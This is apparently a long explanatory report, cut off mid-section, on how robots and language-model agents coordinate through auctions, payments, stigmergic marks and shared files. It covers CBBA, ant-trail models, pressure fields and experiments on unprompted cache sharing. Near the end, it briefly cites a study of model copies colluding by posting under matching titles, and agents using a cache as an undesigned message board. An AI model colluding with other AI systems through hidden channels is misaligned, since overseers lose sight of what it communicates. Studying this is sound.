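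Smith wrote the protocol for machines solving one problem together. Rival firms could use the same messages, but B1 alone judges the bids and could always favour B2. The protocol also doesn't check whether A2's bid is true.

### An auction without an auctioneer

In Contract Net, somebody has to announce each task and choose the winner. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed that role with the consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA. Each robot builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks that it plans to do. For charging slots, it repeats three steps:

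1. **Bid.** It adds the slot that is worth most to it, if its bid beats the highest bid it knows of for that slot. It continues until its bundle is full or it can't win anything more.
2. **Pass on.** It sends its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each slot, with the name of the bidder.
3. **Drop.** If another robot has outbid it, it drops that slot and every slot it added afterwards, because it valued the later ones on the assumption that it would have the earlier one.

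The robots stop when their lists no longer change. They don't all have to be in range of one another, since the highest bids spread from neighbour to neighbour.

The outcome can be much worse than the best possible one. Suppose A1 and B1 can each use one slot and value the two available slots as follows.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 8 |
| B1 | 8 | 1 |

Both robots bid for slot 1. A1 wins with a bid of 9 and B1 takes slot 2, for a total value of 10. If they had swapped slots, the total would have been 16. A1 would have lost only 1 and B1 would have gained 7, but each bid contains only the value of one slot to one robot.

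The auction's total is at least half the best possible. When each robot takes one slot, the proof is short. The highest bid wins first, and that award rules out at most two pairings from the best assignment, one with the same robot and one with the same slot. Neither can be worth more than the winning bid. The same holds for each later award, so the best assignment is worth at most twice as much as the auction's. The total can fall almost to half. If A1's values were 9 and 8.9 and B1's were 8.9 and 0, the auction would yield 9 out of a possible 17.8.

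For whole bundles, the guarantee requires that a slot never become more valuable to a robot because the robot has added other slots. The network must also stay connected, at least over time, so that every bid eventually reaches every robot. The robots need accurate information and must bid their true values. Choi and colleagues show that robots with differing information still reach an assignment without conflicts, though its value may be lower.

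Typical results are much better than the worst case. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compared CBBA with the exact optimum in 4,000 simulated worlds. CBBA's median score was 81 to 84 per cent of the optimum. A variant in which robots bid on groups of nearby tasks reached about 97 per cent in the same number of rounds or fewer.

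The condition on values fails whenever tasks are worth more together than separately. For example, two half-hour slots may be useless on their own if a robot needs a full hour to reach its first customer. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) addresses this problem for satellites that divide up observations. It adjusts, or "warps", each bid so that the satellites can still reach agreement.

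Poor radio links are another weakness. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) cites simulations and hardware studies in which they materially affected such schemes. Until the bids have spread, two robots may each record themselves as the winner of the same slot, so the charger's own controller should make the final decision on which one docks.

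### When a robot overstates its bid

CBBA ensures that the robots agree on who made the highest bid, but it can't verify that the bid was honest. In the example, B1 could win slot 1 by claiming that the slot is worth 10. This lie happens to raise the total to 16, because A1 then takes slot 2. But A1 can reply with 11, and after a few such rounds the bids no longer show who needs the slot.

In a worse case, C1 values the slots at 2 and 1 but bids 50 for each and ignores the one-slot limit, which every robot applies to itself. All the robots agree that C1 has won both, and the total falls from 10 to 3. The filters for repeated averaging protect a group by discarding the highest reports, but an auction can't do that because the highest report decides the winner. Signatures would stop C1 from inventing bids in A1's name, but not from inflating its own.

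An arbiter could inspect each robot's schedule and reject false bids. Without one, the firms can use payments, performance records or caps.

**Payments** can make truthful reporting each owner's best strategy. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the group chooses the assignment with the highest total reported value, and each owner pays for the loss their robot causes the others. In the example, B1 gets slot 1 and its owner pays 1, because A1 would get a slot worth 9 instead of 8 if B1 were absent. A1's owner pays nothing, since B1 would get slot 1 with or without A1. If A1's owner claimed that slot 1 was worth 20, A1 would win it, but the owner would pay 7 and be left with 2 instead of 8.

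This works only if the robots find the best assignment, which CBBA often fails to do. With seven robots and seven slots there are only 5,040 assignments, so every robot can check them all. To do without an arbiter, the firms need a common currency, a consensus protocol that gives every robot the same list of bids, and identical code to compute the prices. The money should go to someone outside the auction, because firms that shared it would gain by pushing up one another's payments. The payments also don't prevent bidders from colluding.

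**Performance records** compare what a robot claimed with what it did. If C1 says it needs 30 kilowatt-hours and the charger's meter shows it took 10, the others could count its next bids at a third of their face value. The firms need a meter they all trust, a shared log that nobody can alter alone, and identities that a robot can't replace to get a clean record. A delivery's urgency is harder to measure than electricity, so records reveal only some lies. They also do little to deter a robot that is about to leave the yard.

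Capping bids limits the damage from lies without detecting them. Each firm could get 100 bidding points a week, so C1's two bids of 50 would use up the whole allowance. The firms then need only a reliable count of points spent and a fixed list of members. However, two charger controllers that don't communicate could both accept C1's last 50 points, so the count needs consensus or a single owner. The cap disadvantages any firm whose needs really are greater that week.

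For a yard with three known firms, caps are the easiest of the three options to enforce, and the firms can add payments later if the caps prove too rigid.

### Sharing what would change a decision

The auction missed the best assignment because A1 never revealed that its second choice was almost as good as its first. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way for language-model agents to share this kind of information. Each agent sends its neighbours its decision and a "sensitivity", which describes how that decision would change if conditions changed. For example, a supplier might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10 per cent.

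In each round, an agent receives its neighbours' messages, makes a decision and writes its own sensitivity. A formula or a language model then combines the neighbours' sensitivities into a few shared variables, such as a target inventory, which guide the next decision. If the whole group needs one value, the protocol takes the median of the agents' values.

Chopra and colleagues compared this with agents that exchanged decisions and free-form reasons. All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, and each configuration had three to five trials.

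- **Supply chain.** In the Beer Game, each firm in a chain sees only its own stock and its neighbour's orders, so a small change in demand can cause wild swings further up. After customer demand doubled, the protocol cut total cost from $7,300 to $4,251 and orders settled in three or four rounds instead of more than ten. Numerical sensitivities were slightly worse than written ones, at $4,680.
- **Fishing.** Twelve companies shared a fish stock for eight seasons. The protocol improved the sustainability score by 25.2 per cent and kept the stock viable for two more seasons, but it delayed the collapse without preventing it.
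- **Choosing a film showing.** Twenty agents had to agree on a time and price. Between 70 and 75 per cent agreed under the protocol, even when 60 per cent of the links were missing, compared with at most 35 per cent without it.

The supply-chain result is large, but it comes from a few trials with an old model. The protocol also gave agents both the sensitivities and the shared variables computed from them, so the tests don't separate their effects. Chopra and colleagues assume that agents are cooperative and act in step, and leave protection against false sensitivities to future work. The median limits the effect of one extreme value, but it can't detect when a fishing company promises restraint and then sends out its whole fleet.

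In the slot example, A1 would report that it loses 1 by moving to slot 2, and B1 would report that it loses 7 by making the same move. The robots could then find the assignment worth 16. But if A1 and B1 belong to rival firms, an honest A1 will have to move every night, and it will soon have a reason to claim that it loses 8. The protocol suits A1, A2 and A3 better, because their shared owner gains nothing when one of them exaggerates.

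## Coordinating through marks left in a shared environment

Auctions, bargains and votes all require the robots to exchange messages, which is a lot of effort for a decision as small and frequent as which lane to take. Suppose a north lane and a south lane both lead from the chargers to the gate. A robot that gets through a lane could leave a mark there, and later robots could use the marks to choose a lane.

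### From termites to a general mechanism

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999) describes the puzzle he was addressing, which is that each insect seems to work alone, yet the colony's work looks organised. Some biologists had treated the colony as a single organism with its own laws, while others thought the organisation existed only in the observer's eye. Grassé proposed that the half-built nest guides the insects' work.

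Termites build pillars from soil pellets soaked in pheromone, a chemical that attracts other termites. At first they drop the pellets at random. Once a heap reaches a critical size, its scent attracts termites that add more pellets, which strengthen the scent, and a pillar grows. If there are too few builders, the scent fades before the next termite passes, and no pillar forms.

The idea that insects must have a coordinator persisted for decades. *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007) reports that researchers in the 1980s still argued that the queen of one paper wasp species set the pace of her workers and coordinated them. A 2006 study showed that the queen does not pace or coordinate the workers.

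### Types of trace

Theraulaz and Bonabeau distinguish quantitative from qualitative stigmergy. Quantitative traces vary only in strength, and a stronger trace makes a response more likely. Qualitative traces differ in kind, and each kind triggers a different action.

A trace can also be either a marker that an agent leaves as a signal or the work itself. Biologists call the second kind "sematectonic". *Social Cognition, Artefacts, and Stigmergy Revisited* (2016) credits Dipple and colleagues with combining the two distinctions into four types.

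| | Marker | The work itself |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | An ant's pheromone trail | A footpath that attracts more walkers as it wears |
| Qualitative | A "free" sign on a charger | A half-built wasp nest |

The types overlap, and Heylighen treats them as points on a continuum. A termite's pellet, for instance, is building material and also carries scent.

One species of solitary wasp uses qualitative traces to build a mud funnel over its nest. It builds in five stages, and the shape at the end of each stage triggers the next, so the wasp needs no memory of its progress. But it also can't tell a false cue from a real one. When an experimenter made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel, the wasp responded as it would to a new nest hole and built a second funnel on top of the first.

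Other wasps build combs together, and their rules need some randomness. In Theraulaz and Bonabeau's account, a wasp adds a cell with probability 0.55 at a site with three existing walls and 0.057 at a site with two. Simulated wasps that used these probabilities built round combs like those in nature. When they always built at both kinds of site, the combs came out ragged and lobed.

Agents that respond to the same trace may also get in one another's way. To prevent this, Heylighen adds a second rule, that agents keep a minimum distance from one another. Wolves that move toward their prey while keeping away from one another end up surrounding it, although none of them planned to.

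### The double bridge

In the best-known experiments on quantitative traces, ants had to cross a bridge with two branches to get from their nest to some food. When the branches were equally long, the ants at first used both about equally. Then, by chance, a few more ants took one branch and left more pheromone on it, which attracted still more ants, until most of them used it. The branch that most ants ended up using varied from trial to trial.

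Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, modelled this with a choice rule. If branch A has A marks and branch B has B marks, the probability of choosing branch A is

P = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ).

A larger k increases the number of marks needed to influence the choice, and a larger n increases the effect of a given lead. With k = 20 and n = 2, a lead of 10 marks to 0 gives branch A a probability of 900/1,300, or 69 per cent. A lead of 50 to 0 gives 92 per cent. A small early difference can therefore grow into a commitment to one branch. *How many more is different?* (2025) reports k = 6 and n = 2 for black garden ants. With those values, a lead of 10 to 0 would give 88 per cent.

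The exponent n determines whether the leading branch's share of the marks grows. Suppose branch A has 60 of 100 marks and k = 20. With n = 2, it attracts 64 per cent of the next ants, so its share grows. With n = 1, it attracts only 57 per cent, so its share shrinks.

The rule describes traffic at a fork, but individual ants may not follow it. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, tracked ants in an open arena. Each ant turned in proportion to the difference in pheromone between its two sides, divided by the total on both sides, which resembles n = 1. Ants also wander off course at random, and simulations combining the two behaviours put about 70 per cent of the ants on one branch. In robots, the designer can choose n directly.

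When one branch is shorter, the colony usually selects it without any ant having to compare the two lengths. The ants that happen to take the short branch return first, so that branch has more pheromone when the next ants leave the nest.

The method fails if the short branch is added late. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, ran 18 trials in which the only route at first was a long branch, and added a branch half as long after 30 minutes. The colonies generally stayed on the long branch because ants kept renewing its trail. This lock-in could also keep the robots on a slower route if someone cleared a quicker lane halfway through the evening.

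### How fast marks should fade

Most systems of this kind let marks evaporate. If a fraction ρ of the marks fades in each step, then

marks(t + 1) = (1 − ρ) × marks(t) + new marks.

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and robots add 5 marks to a lane in every step. The total settles at 50, where 5 marks fade and 5 arrive in each step. If the robots stop using the lane, the number of marks halves about every 6.6 steps.

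Suppose the robots together make five trips per step, leave one mark per trip, and choose between two equally good lanes by Deneubourg's rule with k = 20 and n = 2. On average, the traffic ends up divided between the lanes as follows.

| Fading rate | Total marks | Steps for an unused trail to halve | Long-run split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 13.5 | 96–4 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 6.6 | 80–20 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 3.1 | 50–50 |

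With n = 2, one lane can win only if the total number of marks exceeds 2k, which is 40. If marks fade at a rate of 0.2, they disappear too quickly for the robots to commit to either lane. The same failure occurs in termites when there are too few builders.

Marks that fade more slowly preserve more experience but make a bad trail harder to abandon. Suppose a pallet blocks the favoured lane, and robots that run into it turn back and mark the other lane. The open lane has more marks than the blocked one after 5 steps if the marks fade at a rate of 0.1, and after 13 steps if the rate is 0.05.

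Manoj and Prasath (2026), in *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective*, make this trade-off precise. In their model, ants minimise their expected costs while discounting later costs and rewards, and the discount rate equals the pheromone's evaporation rate. The trail guides ants optimally only after it has settled, and it lags behind any change by about one pheromone lifetime, which is about ten steps at an evaporation rate of 0.1.

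Evaporation doesn't cure lock-in if the old route still works, because the robots that use it keep renewing its marks. Making the marks depend on results works better. Some ants, for example, leave more pheromone on the way back from better food. Suppose the north lane starts with 80 per cent of the traffic, but the south lane becomes twice as quick and robots now leave two marks for each trip through it. At a rate of 0.1, the traffic gradually moves until about 97 per cent uses the south lane.

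That only works if some robots still try the south lane. At a rate of 0.05, only 4 per cent would be using the lane when it improved, so designers often make a fixed share of choices random.

Ant mills are a different failure. Army ants that lose the main column sometimes follow one another's scent in a circle until they die of exhaustion. Each lap renews the trail, so evaporation can't break the circle. Robots that marked every junction they passed while looking for a free waiting bay could get stuck in the same way. To prevent this, each robot should leave marks only after it finishes a trip and remember which junctions it has already tried.

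Manoj and Prasath's model can fail in a related way, which they call camping. If the reward for being near returning ants is too strong, outbound ants gather at the busiest part of the trail and don't reach the food.

### Ant colony optimization

Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz (2000), in *Ant algorithms and stigmergy*, explain how the same mechanism can search for good solutions to a planning problem. Their main example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Simulated ants build tours and leave numbers on the roads in place of pheromone. The original version, Ant System, works like this:

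```
put the same small amount of pheromone on every road
repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    for each ant:
        start in some city
        while there are cities it has not visited:
            from city i, go to unvisited city j with
            probability proportional to
            pheromone(i, j)^α × (1 / distance(i, j))^β
        return to the start
        L = length of the ant's tour
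    for each road:
        pheromone = (1 − ρ) × pheromone
    for each ant:
        for each road on its tour:
            pheromone = pheromone + Q / L
output the shortest tour found
```

Dorigo and colleagues report that α = 1, β = 5, ρ = 0.5 and Q = 100 worked best in experiments, with as many ants as cities. With Q = 100, a tour of length 40 adds 2.5 to each of its roads, and one of length 50 adds 2. An ant choosing between a city 2 kilometres away and one 3 kilometres away, with equal pheromone on both roads, picks the nearer one 88 per cent of the time. The farther road needs about 7.6 times as much pheromone to be equally attractive.

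Each part of the formula prevents a failure. Without the distances (β = 0), the ants soon all repeat the same mediocre tour. Without the pheromone (α = 0), they mostly go to the nearest city and learn nothing from earlier tours. Evaporation removes the marks left in the first rounds, when the tours were mostly random, and the list of visited cities keeps an ant from visiting the same city twice.

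Ant System didn't match the best methods for this problem, but it compared well with other general-purpose methods, and later versions improved on it. Some of these versions include an optional central step, such as adding extra pheromone to the best tour so far. That step needs a component that receives every ant's result. One robot's route planner can easily include such a component, but three firms would have to agree on who runs it.

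### TERMES: building to a plan

Theraulaz and Bonabeau also simulated wasps that place bricks according to the bricks around them. The simulated wasps built structures that resemble real nests, but it is hard to predict what a given set of rules will build. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) presents TERMES, a system that solves the reverse problem. A user specifies a structure, and a program generates rules that guarantee climbing robots will build it.

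1. Before work starts, the program plans one-way routes over the site, so that robots don't meet head-on.
2. A robot picks up a brick, enters at the start of the route and climbs over the bricks that are already there.
3. At each position it compares the height of the structure with the heights next to it. It adds its brick only if the plan calls for one and the result will still be climbable, with no step higher than one brick and no narrow gap that a later brick would have to fit into.
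4. It leaves by the exit and fetches another brick.

Each robot can sense the bricks near it, so the robots don't exchange messages about what they have done. The guarantee holds for any number of robots, and Werfel and colleagues demonstrated the system with three.

The TERMES robots can build without an integrator only because the program has already set the design and the traffic rules, which is another case of a good division of work made in advance. The robots also rely on correct traces, so a misplaced brick could mislead them much as the hole misled the wasp. A robot that broke down on a one-way route could delay those behind it.

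### Pressure fields for language-model agents

Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, applied the idea to language models that improve a shared piece of work. The work is divided into regions, and each has a "pressure", a score that measures how bad its current state is. The agents send one another no messages. In each round, or tick, the system takes four steps:

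1. It lowers each region's fitness and confidence scores slightly, so that no region counts as finished forever.
2. Agents propose changes to regions whose pressure is above a threshold.
3. Software tests each proposal on a separate copy.
4. The system applies the best proposals that reduce pressure and don't conflict, raises the scores of the changed regions and leaves those regions alone for a short time.

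Rodriguez tested this on scheduling five days of meetings, with each two-hour block as a region. Pressure rose with empty slots, double-booked people and uneven use of rooms. A run succeeded if it placed every meeting without a double booking within 50 ticks. All the methods used the same small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each method had 270 runs.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
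|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure field | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 48.5% |
| Conversation among three roles | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| "Hierarchical" control | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Blocks in a fixed order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Blocks in a random order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

The gap is large, but the baselines were weak. The hierarchical method worked on one block per tick, always the one with the highest pressure. When the model failed to improve that block, the method chose it again, and two-thirds of its runs made no changes. A manager that moved on after a few failures would probably have done much better. The fixed and random methods accepted any change in the right format, even one that made the schedule worse. The pressure field also used about 617,000 tokens per run, compared with 161,000 for conversation and 38,000 for hierarchical control, although it used 12 per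 cent fewer per success than conversation.

On easy problems, one agent solved 25 of 30, two solved 28 and four solved 25, so the results don't show that several agents coordinated better than one. The benefit probably came from working on several blocks at once and rejecting bad changes. The system has no planner, but all proposals pass through the same selection step, which acts as a merge gate.

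Rodriguez also proves that the system settles. If every accepted change lowers its own region's pressure by at least δ and raises the pressure of each of the other n − 1 regions by at most ε, the system reaches a stable state within

P₀ / (δ − (n − 1)ε)

ticks, where P₀ is the starting pressure. In the experiments ε was 0, the smallest improvement was 1, and the starting pressure averaged 12.7 and never exceeded 42. Every run should therefore have settled within 42 ticks. But more than half failed to produce a valid schedule in 50, for two reasons.

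The proof counts only ticks in which the system applies a change, and in 88.3 per cent of ticks it applied none. The theorem also assumes that an agent will find an improvement whenever one is needed, which is the hard part for a small model. A stable state need not be a solution, because unscheduled meetings add to the total pressure but not to any region's. Every region can therefore be below its threshold while some meetings still have no room.

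The theory of decay also fits poorly. Rodriguez argues that decay lets the system escape from a poor stable state by eventually raising the pressure again, but in the paper's formula a region's pressure depends only on its contents, not on the scores that decay. In the experiment, the system solved 29 of 30 easy problems with decay and 26 of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

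The pressure figures are inconsistent. Hierarchical control accepted only changes that reduced pressure, yet its average final pressure on hard problems was 88.0, more than twice the highest starting value. The success rates are therefore more trustworthy than the comparisons of final pressure. They support using a measurable score and a strict check to improve work that divides into nearly separate parts, but they provide little evidence about stigmergy among many agents.

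### Stale marks and false trails

Pheromone fades by itself, but an entry in a file or database stays until someone changes it. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) describes the problem on blockchains, where every change costs a fee. If nobody pays to close an expired task, agents may keep trying to do it indefinitely. The paper suggests giving each entry a deadline or gradually reducing the payment for an old task. The fee discourages spam, but it also discourages cleaning up.

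Gradual fading suits marks that record a quantity, but a mark that reads "free" can't be partly true, so it needs an expiry time after which robots ignore it. In *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, Paredes García (2026) proves a general rule that details can safely be left out of a trace only if no agent would respond differently without them. For example, if robots trust a mark from two minutes ago but not one from two hours ago, every mark needs a timestamp.

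False trails are harder to deal with, because honest robots reinforce them. Suppose C1 writes one false mark per step in the north lane to keep the south lane for itself. At a fading rate of 0.1, this maintains a trail of 10. If neither lane has any other marks, 69 per cent of the other robots will go north, and each will leave a genuine mark there. With the settings above, the north lane can then keep about 80 per cent of the traffic after C1 stops writing false marks. A faster fading rate makes this less likely but also weakens true marks.

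Signed marks help because robots can ignore marks from unknown writers and see how many each known robot has left. The signature doesn't show that C1 drove the lane, so the firms also need a write limit. If each robot may leave only one mark every five steps, C1 can maintain an average of 2 false marks, which attract 55 per cent of the traffic instead of 69. A sensor at the end of each lane could do better by allowing one mark per completed trip. Because erasing a true trail works as well as writing a false one, the firms should also stop robots from deleting one another's marks.

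### Choosing a lane in the yard

The ant rule would work poorly in the yard if used unchanged. Ants benefit from gathering on one good trail, but seven robots in one narrow lane block one another. Ants face this problem too. *Analytical and Numerical Investigation of Ant Behavior Under Crowded Conditions* (2008) describes a narrow bridge with two branches, where ants that met head-on pushed one another back. About 60 per cent of those pushed back took the other branch, and the colony ended up using both.

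The robots can get a similar effect by leaving marks in inverse proportion to travel time, for example 2 after a five-minute trip and 1 after a ten-minute trip, so that a crowded lane gets fewer marks. They should also use n = 1. With k = 20, a fading rate of 0.1 and one lane twice as quick as the other, 97 per cent of the robots take the quicker lane when n = 2, but only 74 per cent do when n = 1.

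If a step lasts five minutes, a rate of 0.1 halves an unused trail in about 33 minutes, which is slow for an evening rush. Raising the rate to 0.2 cuts this to about 16 minutes, and lowering k to 10 keeps the split at 74 per cent. One choice in ten should be random, so that each lane gets at least 5 per cent of the traffic. With five trips per step, a robot would then try an unpopular lane about once every 20 minutes and find out whether it had improved.

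Marks can also show where robots have been recently. Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained simulated robots to carry pellets through a narrow tunnel while reading a map of fading marks near them. Up to eight robots learned to work together, reducing congestion by dividing the work unevenly, so that some made many more trips than others. The robots all shared one task, whereas firm C would want something in return for keeping C1 out of the way.

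Marks can't guarantee exclusive use, so any stretch too narrow for two robots to pass needs its own controller, as each charger does.

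## Language-model agents that share files, boards and memory

A robot can learn little more from a pheromone-style mark than how popular a lane is. A robot controlled by a language model can also read and write text, so the marks can be notes, task lists or whole programs. They may be kept in storage that people set up for another purpose.

### How storage becomes a medium

In a code repository, the trace is the work itself, since the next agent can see what is missing from a half-finished program. A task list or message board holds markers instead. A cache stores results so that programs don't have to fetch or compute them again, and an agent that uses a cached result may already be using another agent's work.

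Programmers have long used shared storage to coordinate programs. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* traces the idea to Linda, David Gelernter's coordination language. Programs in Linda leave records, called tuples, in a shared space, where other programs can read or remove them. The program that leaves a record doesn't need to know which program will use it, or when. In the yard, B1 could leave the record "crate 7, to the gate", and any robot with enough charge could remove it and do the job. Removing the record also claims the job, because no other robot can then find it.

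Blackboard systems, which AI researchers developed in the 1970s, let several specialist programs share one record of a problem. In speech recognition, for example, one program could post a guess at a syllable and another could use it to guess the word.

An ordinary file has no equivalent of Linda's removal step, so a task list needs some other way to handle claims. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* describes blockchain task boards on which each task is marked "open", "claimed" or "done". If several agents claim a task at once, only one succeeds, but the others still pay a fee. An agent can also claim a task and never finish it, much as Cursor's agents failed to release their lock. The suggested remedy is to require a deposit and reopen the task automatically after a deadline.

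Some products now have a built-in board. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a preview feature of Antigravity, the company's tool for writing software with AI. A user starts a swarm of named agents, which split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board. A verifier then checks their work. This separate check is useful because agents that read the same board can all pick up the same mistake from it.

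Agents can also coordinate through a single file. In *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (2026), the user pointed four Antigravity agents to a shared file, architecture.md, which served as their decision log.

Unlike a direct message, a note on a board may never reach anyone. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave five copies of a model private workspaces and a shared message board. Messages stayed on the board, but an agent received them only if it chose to read the board.

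### What agents gain by sharing

Sharing can help a lot when one agent's discovery saves the others work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues gave agents a shared directory and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working independently, and the advantage grew with team size.

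In another test, agents tried to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits. Four communicating copies of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a 1,957-byte program with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The best program from four copies working independently was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes.

Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. Their agents also knew they had teammates and had instructions to share what they found.

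### Agents that did not know about one another

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) cite a case from July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 AI agents used a shared cache as a message board, although nobody had designed it for communication. They tested whether agents would use one another's results without being told that other agents existed.

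Each run had four copies of one model and a store of named entries. Each agent had at most 20 steps. In each step, it could list the entry names, read an entry, write an entry or submit its answer. The prompt described the store as a place to save intermediate work so that the agent wouldn't have to repeat it. Entries didn't show who had written them.

Two of the agents each had half of one calculation. In one run with GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had to find `C_B`, the sum of the digits of 861298, and agent 2 had to find `C_A`, the sum of the digits of 659838. Both had to submit `C_A` times `C_B`, but neither had the other's number. Agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a sequence and had all the information they needed.

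| Step | Agent 0 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists the store, which is empty | Same | Same | Same |
| 1 | Writes `C_B` = 34 | Writes `C_A` = 39 | Writes `eighth_term` = 52 | Writes `eighth_term` = 77 |
| 2 | Lists the store and sees `C_A` | Lists the store and sees `C_B` | Reads `eighth_term`, gets 77 | Reads `eighth_term`, gets 77 |
| 3 | Reads `C_A`, gets 39 | Reads `C_B`, gets 34 | Submits 52 | Submits 77 |
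| 4 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again | – | – |
| 5 | Submits 1,326 | Submits 1,326 | – | – |

Agents 0 and 2 submitted the right answer, 34 × 39 = 1,326, less than three minutes into the run. Agents 1 and 3 happened to choose the same name for their entries, so agent 3's entry replaced agent 1's. A less careful agent might have submitted the stored value, 77, but agent 1 noticed that this was wrong for its own problem and submitted the correct answer, 52.

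A run counted as a joint success if the two agents that each held half of a calculation both submitted the right answer. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 48 of 50 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30 of 40, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no joint successes in 50 runs each. A company's more advanced model therefore did not always coordinate better than its less advanced one.

A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system. The rebuilt version gave 50 of 50 for GPT-6 Astra, 39 of 50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 1 of 50 for Claude Sonnet 5. It agreed less well with the original for some other models. 49 of the 50 GPT-5.4 runs were lost because the software couldn't parse the model's replies.

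### A private store and a missing sentence

The prompt in these runs told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". In a follow-up, Abrahamsson and colleagues removed that clause from some runs and, in others, gave each agent a private store that looked exactly like the shared one. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results, out of 50 runs in the original version and 50 in the rebuilt one.

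| Store | Told to check again | Runs in which a paired agent wrote | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Joint successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 28 and 23 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Joint successes fell from 49 and 47 to 0, which was almost certain to happen because neither agent could compute the answer without the other's half. The result does confirm that the agents had no other way to get the answer, such as a clue in the prompt.

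Removing the sentence had a more surprising effect, which the step-by-step records explain. Every paired agent listed the store at the start, when it was still empty, and the agent's partner usually wrote an entry one step later. With the sentence, 99 of 100 paired agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one then listed the store again, found the entry and read it. Without the sentence, none listed the store again after their partner had written, and many also did not write down their own half.

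Two agents can coordinate through a store only if one writes its result and the other then checks the store. The models that rarely coordinated mostly failed at the writing step. In all 100 runs of the original version of the test, Gemini 3.7 Flash's paired agents wrote nothing. But when the researchers put each half into the store before the run began, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in all 50 runs of each version. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 runs of one version and all 50 of the other.

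Across the main study and its replications, a listing displayed another agent's entry in 501 runs, and an agent read such an entry in 493 of them. So if a firm's robots ignored a shared store when tested with copies of themselves, the firm shouldn't assume they will always ignore it. They may start using it as soon as another firm's robots write something useful there.

### Using a result and meaning to share it

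The experiment shows that agents used one another's output, but not that they intended to communicate. GPT-6 Astra's agents wrote about as often in a private store as in a shared one, as we would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. But they couldn't tell which kind of store they had, so the similar rates don't show what they would write if they knew that others could read it.

Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the recorded reasoning of 381 paired agents that had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another party, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. One Claude Haiku 4.5 agent expected a value to be in the cache "from another worker". Most of these agents seem to have been looking up a value named in their task. Written reasoning may be incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that the other 360 never considered that someone else was there.

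Counting reads can also overstate how much agents coordinate. The second researcher ran a version with newly worded tasks, in which agents chose more of the entry names themselves. GPT-5 nano's agents read one another's entries 76 times, in 17 of 50 runs. In 61 of those reads, the agent was returning to an entry it had written but another agent had since overwritten. Many of these entries had names such as "calc" and "temp". None of the 50 runs was a joint success.

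GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell to 13 of 50 in this version. The new wording may have caused the fall, but the model also ran with a lower reasoning setting, so the two effects can't be separated.

The text of the original tasks gave both agents the names `C_A` and `C_B`, so they knew what to look for. Copies of one model may find one another's entries without being given names, by independently choosing the same one. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, studied copies that colluded by posting under matching titles. When they mixed two models, different titles stood out to each model, and the copies of each formed a separate community. Abrahamsson and colleagues didn't mix models, so it is unclear how well robots from three firms would find one another's notes.

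### When every agent can see everything

Sharing has a drawback even when every agent intends it. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, had 32 coding agents work on a hard optimization problem. Each agent could see the programs and scores of all the others in some runs, and of only three or six others in the rest.

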